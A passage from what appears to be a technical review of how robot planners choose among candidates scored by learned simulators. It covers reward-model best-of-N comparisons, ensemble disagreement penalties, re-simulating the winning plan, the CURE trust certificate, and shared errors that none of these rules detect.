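| OASST | −5.6% | +0.9% | −12.1% | +4.2% |
| GEMMA-RM | +4.1% | +5.6% | +22.5% | +25.4% |
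| LLAMA-RM | +12.1% | +12.0% | +58.3% | +57.3% |
| ARMO-RM | +13.1% | +12.4% | +63.7% | +53.2% |

The algorithm prevented the damage from the weakest reward model but gained nothing with the two strongest, and with Mistral-7B and ARMO-RM it did clearly worse than best-of-N. The comparison also favours the algorithm, because Huang and colleagues tuned κ but not N. With a well-chosen N, they found the two methods about equally good. They attribute this to the tasks, where answers are either right or wrong and best-of-N is already close to optimal in theory.

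A designer still has to choose κ, and the best value depends on ε and C, which are usually unknown. The guarantee also requires a fixed source of candidates, so it doesn't cover CEM.

### Combining several simulators

The two rules above take the errors in the scores as given, but averaging several simulators can reduce those errors. Robot learning has long used this idea. PETS, which Chua and colleagues introduced in 2018, plans with an ensemble of simulators and averages their predicted rewards. Two methods from 2020 added pessimism for agents that learn from a fixed set of recordings. MOPO subtracts a penalty from the reward wherever the simulators' predictions are uncertain, and MOReL treats actions for which the predictions differ strongly as if they led to a very bad final state.

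Lu and colleagues apply the idea to the choice among candidates. They train the same simulator three times with different random seeds, and each version predicts a cost for every candidate. They first standardize the costs, so that no version dominates because its costs vary more:

s_m(k) = (cost of candidate k in version m − average cost in version m)/(standard deviation of costs in version m)

The planner then chooses the candidate with the lowest value of

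average of s_m(k) over the versions + w · (standard deviation of s_m(k) over the versions)

The second term penalizes disagreement, and Lu and colleagues set w to 1. With CEM, the planner ranks the candidates by this formula in every round. The next table applies the formula to two grasps, using invented numbers.

| Plan | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Average | Standard deviation | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
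| Handle grasp | −2.4 | −0.2 | 0.2 | −0.80 | 1.14 | 0.34 |
| Rim grasp | −0.7 | −0.6 | −0.5 | −0.60 | 0.08 | −0.52 |

The first version's large error makes the planner choose the handle grasp when it uses the average alone, but with the penalty it chooses the rim grasp.

Each version's error has two parts, one that all versions share and one that is independent between versions, with standard deviation σ. Averaging M versions leaves the shared part unchanged and reduces the standard deviation of the independent part to σ/√M. With three versions, this is 58% of σ, and the optimism that selection produces from the independent part shrinks by the same factor.

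In practice, most of the error is shared between versions. Lu and colleagues measured the independent share as one minus the correlation between two versions' errors on the truly best tenth of the candidates. It was between 0% and 28% for versions that differed only in their random seed. For LeWorldModel on Push-T, it was 20%. At that share, averaging three versions reduces the typical total error by only 7%, and averaging infinitely many would reduce it by 11%.

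Even so, the rule raised success on Push-T.

| Planner with LeWorldModel | Success on Push-T |
|---|---|
| Before the extra training | 88.0% |
| One version after training | 89.6% |
| One version with three times as many candidates | 89.3% |
| Three versions combined | 92.0% |

The planner with three times as many candidates used as much computation as the planner that combined simulators. Its result suggests that the gain came from combining simulators rather than from searching more. The 95% interval for the difference between the two planners is 0.1 to 5.3 percentage points, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

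Push-T was the most favourable case. Over nine comparisons that Lu and colleagues had registered in advance, the rule raised success by only 0.5 percentage points on average, and in three it brought no improvement. On fixed sets of candidates, the rule chose better than a single version in 12 of 18 combinations of simulator, task and training recipe, and in 16 of 18 without the disagreement penalty. On Push-T, however, dropping the penalty lowered success from 92.0% to 90.8%, so it is unclear when the penalty helps.

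The gains tended to be larger where the versions shared less of their error. Combining versions trained with different recipes increased both the independent share of the error and the gain in all six pairs of simulator and task, although no single increase was statistically clear. The rule also takes more time, with one planning call on Wall taking 74 seconds with three versions and 24 seconds with one.

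### Simulating the winner again

Many simulators are random, so the same plan gets a different score in each run. The winning plan's score is usually inflated by luck in the run that selected it. Scoring the plan again in a fresh run removes the effect of that luck, but not the errors that the simulator makes in every run.

Suppose ten plans all have a true value of 0. Each score contains a lasting error, which is the same in every run, and random noise, which changes from run to run. Both are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and independent between plans. The table shows the winner's average score when the planner evaluates it again.

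| Evaluation of the winner | Average score |
|---|---|
| The run that selected it | 2.18 |
| A fresh run of the same simulator | 1.09 |
| A second simulator whose lasting errors have a correlation of 0.5 with the first's | 0.54 |
| A second simulator with unrelated errors | 0 |

The fresh run removes half of the optimism here because noise makes up half of the error variance. Further runs of the same simulator would only measure the remaining 1.09 more precisely.

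Like any second estimate, a fresh run of the chosen plan can correct its predicted value, but it can't improve the choice unless the planner has an alternative to switch to. If the planner simulates ten finalists again and picks the one with the highest new score, noise again affects the selection, and the winning score again tends to be too high.

Tran and Yu (2026), in *Second Thoughts*, use a trained policy as the alternative. Their planner searches for four rounds, with 256 candidates per round and a horizon of eight steps. It then simulates the winning plan and the policy's plan four more times each, with fresh noise. It executes the first action of the winning plan only if that plan's average return exceeds the policy's by more than twice the standard deviation of the policy's four returns. Otherwise it follows the policy.

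If both plans were equally good in the simulator and equally variable, with normal noise, the searched plan would pass this test by luck about 3% of the time. But a threshold this strict can also reject a plan that really is better. According to *Valuing Winners*, corrected estimates vary more, which can make it hard to tell whether a new option really beats an existing default.

Tran and Yu use the test only while the robot gathers training data, and the trained policy acts without planning. The table shows how often that policy succeeded on three simulated tasks that require precision.

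| Task | No planning | Planning without the test | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting an object by hand | 13% | 53% | 49% |
| Assembly | 0% | 29% | 75% |
| Disassembly | 12% | 14% | 35% |
| Average | 8% | 32% | 53% |

These results show how the test affects learning, so they are only indirect evidence about single decisions. The full method also rewards exploration, which may account for some of its lead. In a more direct comparison, Tran and Yu started planners with and without the test from identical states. The planner with the test recovered more often from the policy's failures and turned fewer of its successes into failures. They note that errors in the simulator can still bias the comparison, since the fresh runs measure only the simulator's random variation.

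### Deciding whether to trust the simulator

All the rules so far assume that the scores contain enough information to choose by. CURE, the method in *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues, 2026), tests that assumption first. It computes a certificate from the simulator's measured error and from how often the recordings contain the actions the planner wants to take.

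The certificate compares the planner with an alternative that always takes the same action b:

certificate = (predicted value of the planner's actions − predicted value of b) − ε · D

Here ε is the simulator's root-mean-square error on recordings held back from training, after removing the part of the error that all actions share. D grows as the actions being compared become rarer in the recordings. If the planner always takes an action that makes up a share p of the recordings, and b makes up a share p′, then D = √(1/p + 1/p′).

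In the cup example, the simulator predicts 0.90 for the handle grasp and 0.75 for the rim grasp, an advantage of 0.15. Suppose ε is 0.035 and rim grasps make up 60% of the recordings.

| Share of handle grasps | D | ε · D | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2.4 | 0.08 | +0.07 |
| 0.5% | 14.2 | 0.50 | −0.35 |

When only 0.5% of the recordings are handle grasps, the predicted advantage is much smaller than the possible error. An allowance this large makes sense because an error of 0.50 on those recordings adds only about 0.035 to the root-mean-square error of an otherwise perfect simulator.

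A simulator passes if the certificate is above a small negative tolerance for every fixed action b. Passing shows only that no single action, taken every time, would do much better than the planner. A stricter version for individual situations limits regret relative to all actions common enough in the recordings.

CURE uses the certificate to choose a remedy:

1. It trains three versions of the simulator and computes a certificate for each. One version learns from the recordings as they are, one gives more weight to rare actions, and one also gives more weight to the actions that the planner tends to take.
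2. If no version passes, the robot records new trials of the actions that are missing from the data. CURE then trains the simulators again.
3. Among the versions that pass, it keeps the one with the best certificate.
4. In each situation, it lists the actions whose predicted values are within 2ε of the highest. If only one is left, the robot takes it. If the list includes rarely recorded actions, more recordings are needed. Otherwise the planner simulates more runs and more candidates.

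Kim and colleagues tested CURE on a simulated ball-kicking task, a simulated arm and a robot that pushes blocks on a table. They measured regret on a scale where 0 is the best available action and 1 is a random one. In the simulated block-pushing task, the 22% of decisions that passed had a regret of 0.06, and the rest had 0.38. Selecting decisions by the visual quality of their predicted videos did not reduce regret. The 22% with the sharpest videos, by a standard measure, had a regret of 0.49, compared with 0.26 for the others.

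The certificate also indicates when a larger search is worthwhile. When 5% of the recordings departed from the robot's default action, scoring 128 candidates instead of 16 cut regret from 0.39 to 0.18 with the simulator trained on the planner's own actions. When only 0.5% departed from it, the larger search left regret with the standard simulator at about 0.75. Averaging 16 simulated runs per action instead of one showed the same pattern, because extra runs reduce noise but not lasting errors.

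The next table gives average regret over four tasks. At the lowest share of unusual actions, CURE collected 300 new recordings, and Kim and colleagues gave the pessimistic rules the same recordings.

| Method | 0.5% unusual actions | 5% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard simulator | 0.69 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| Standard simulator with the new recordings | 0.44 | not needed | not needed |
| Score each action by its worst simulated run | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
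| Lower bound from ten simulators | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| CURE | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.11 |

Most of the improvement in the first column came from new data rather than a better way of choosing. This limits the method, because a robot that cannot safely try the missing actions cannot collect that data. CURE also often withholds approval. It approved only 4% of decisions when unusual actions were rarest, and 37% when they were most common.

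### Errors that all the rules miss

Suppose wet handles slip, but every recording shows dry cups. Every simulator trained on these recordings will predict a firm grip on a wet handle. Early stopping then cannot detect the error from the scores, three simulators make the same wrong prediction, and a fresh run repeats it. InferenceTimePessimism limits how strongly the planner can favour rare candidates, but it gives little protection if the source often proposes handle grasps. CURE can detect that an action is missing from the recordings, but not that the cups were always dry if nothing in the data distinguishes wet cups from dry ones. The recordings it uses to measure error have the same gap.

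Caution about unfamiliar plans is reasonable because simulator errors tend to grow with distance from the training data, as Jia and colleagues note. But we can't tell from that distance whether the simulator overrates or underrates a plan. In the example with three versions, the disagreement penalty would reject the handle grasp even if it were the best plan and only the first version predicted its outcome correctly.

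Kim and colleagues' results are consistent with such losses. When both had the same recordings, scoring actions by their worst simulated run gave slightly higher regret than the standard simulator at all three levels. The standard planner already favours familiar actions to some extent, so the comparison shows the effect of additional caution.

Caution can also prevent a robot from learning that an unfamiliar plan is good. When Kim and colleagues collected 300 new recordings with a planner that stayed close to familiar actions, regret after retraining was 0.41. When they recorded the missing actions instead, regret was 0.30.
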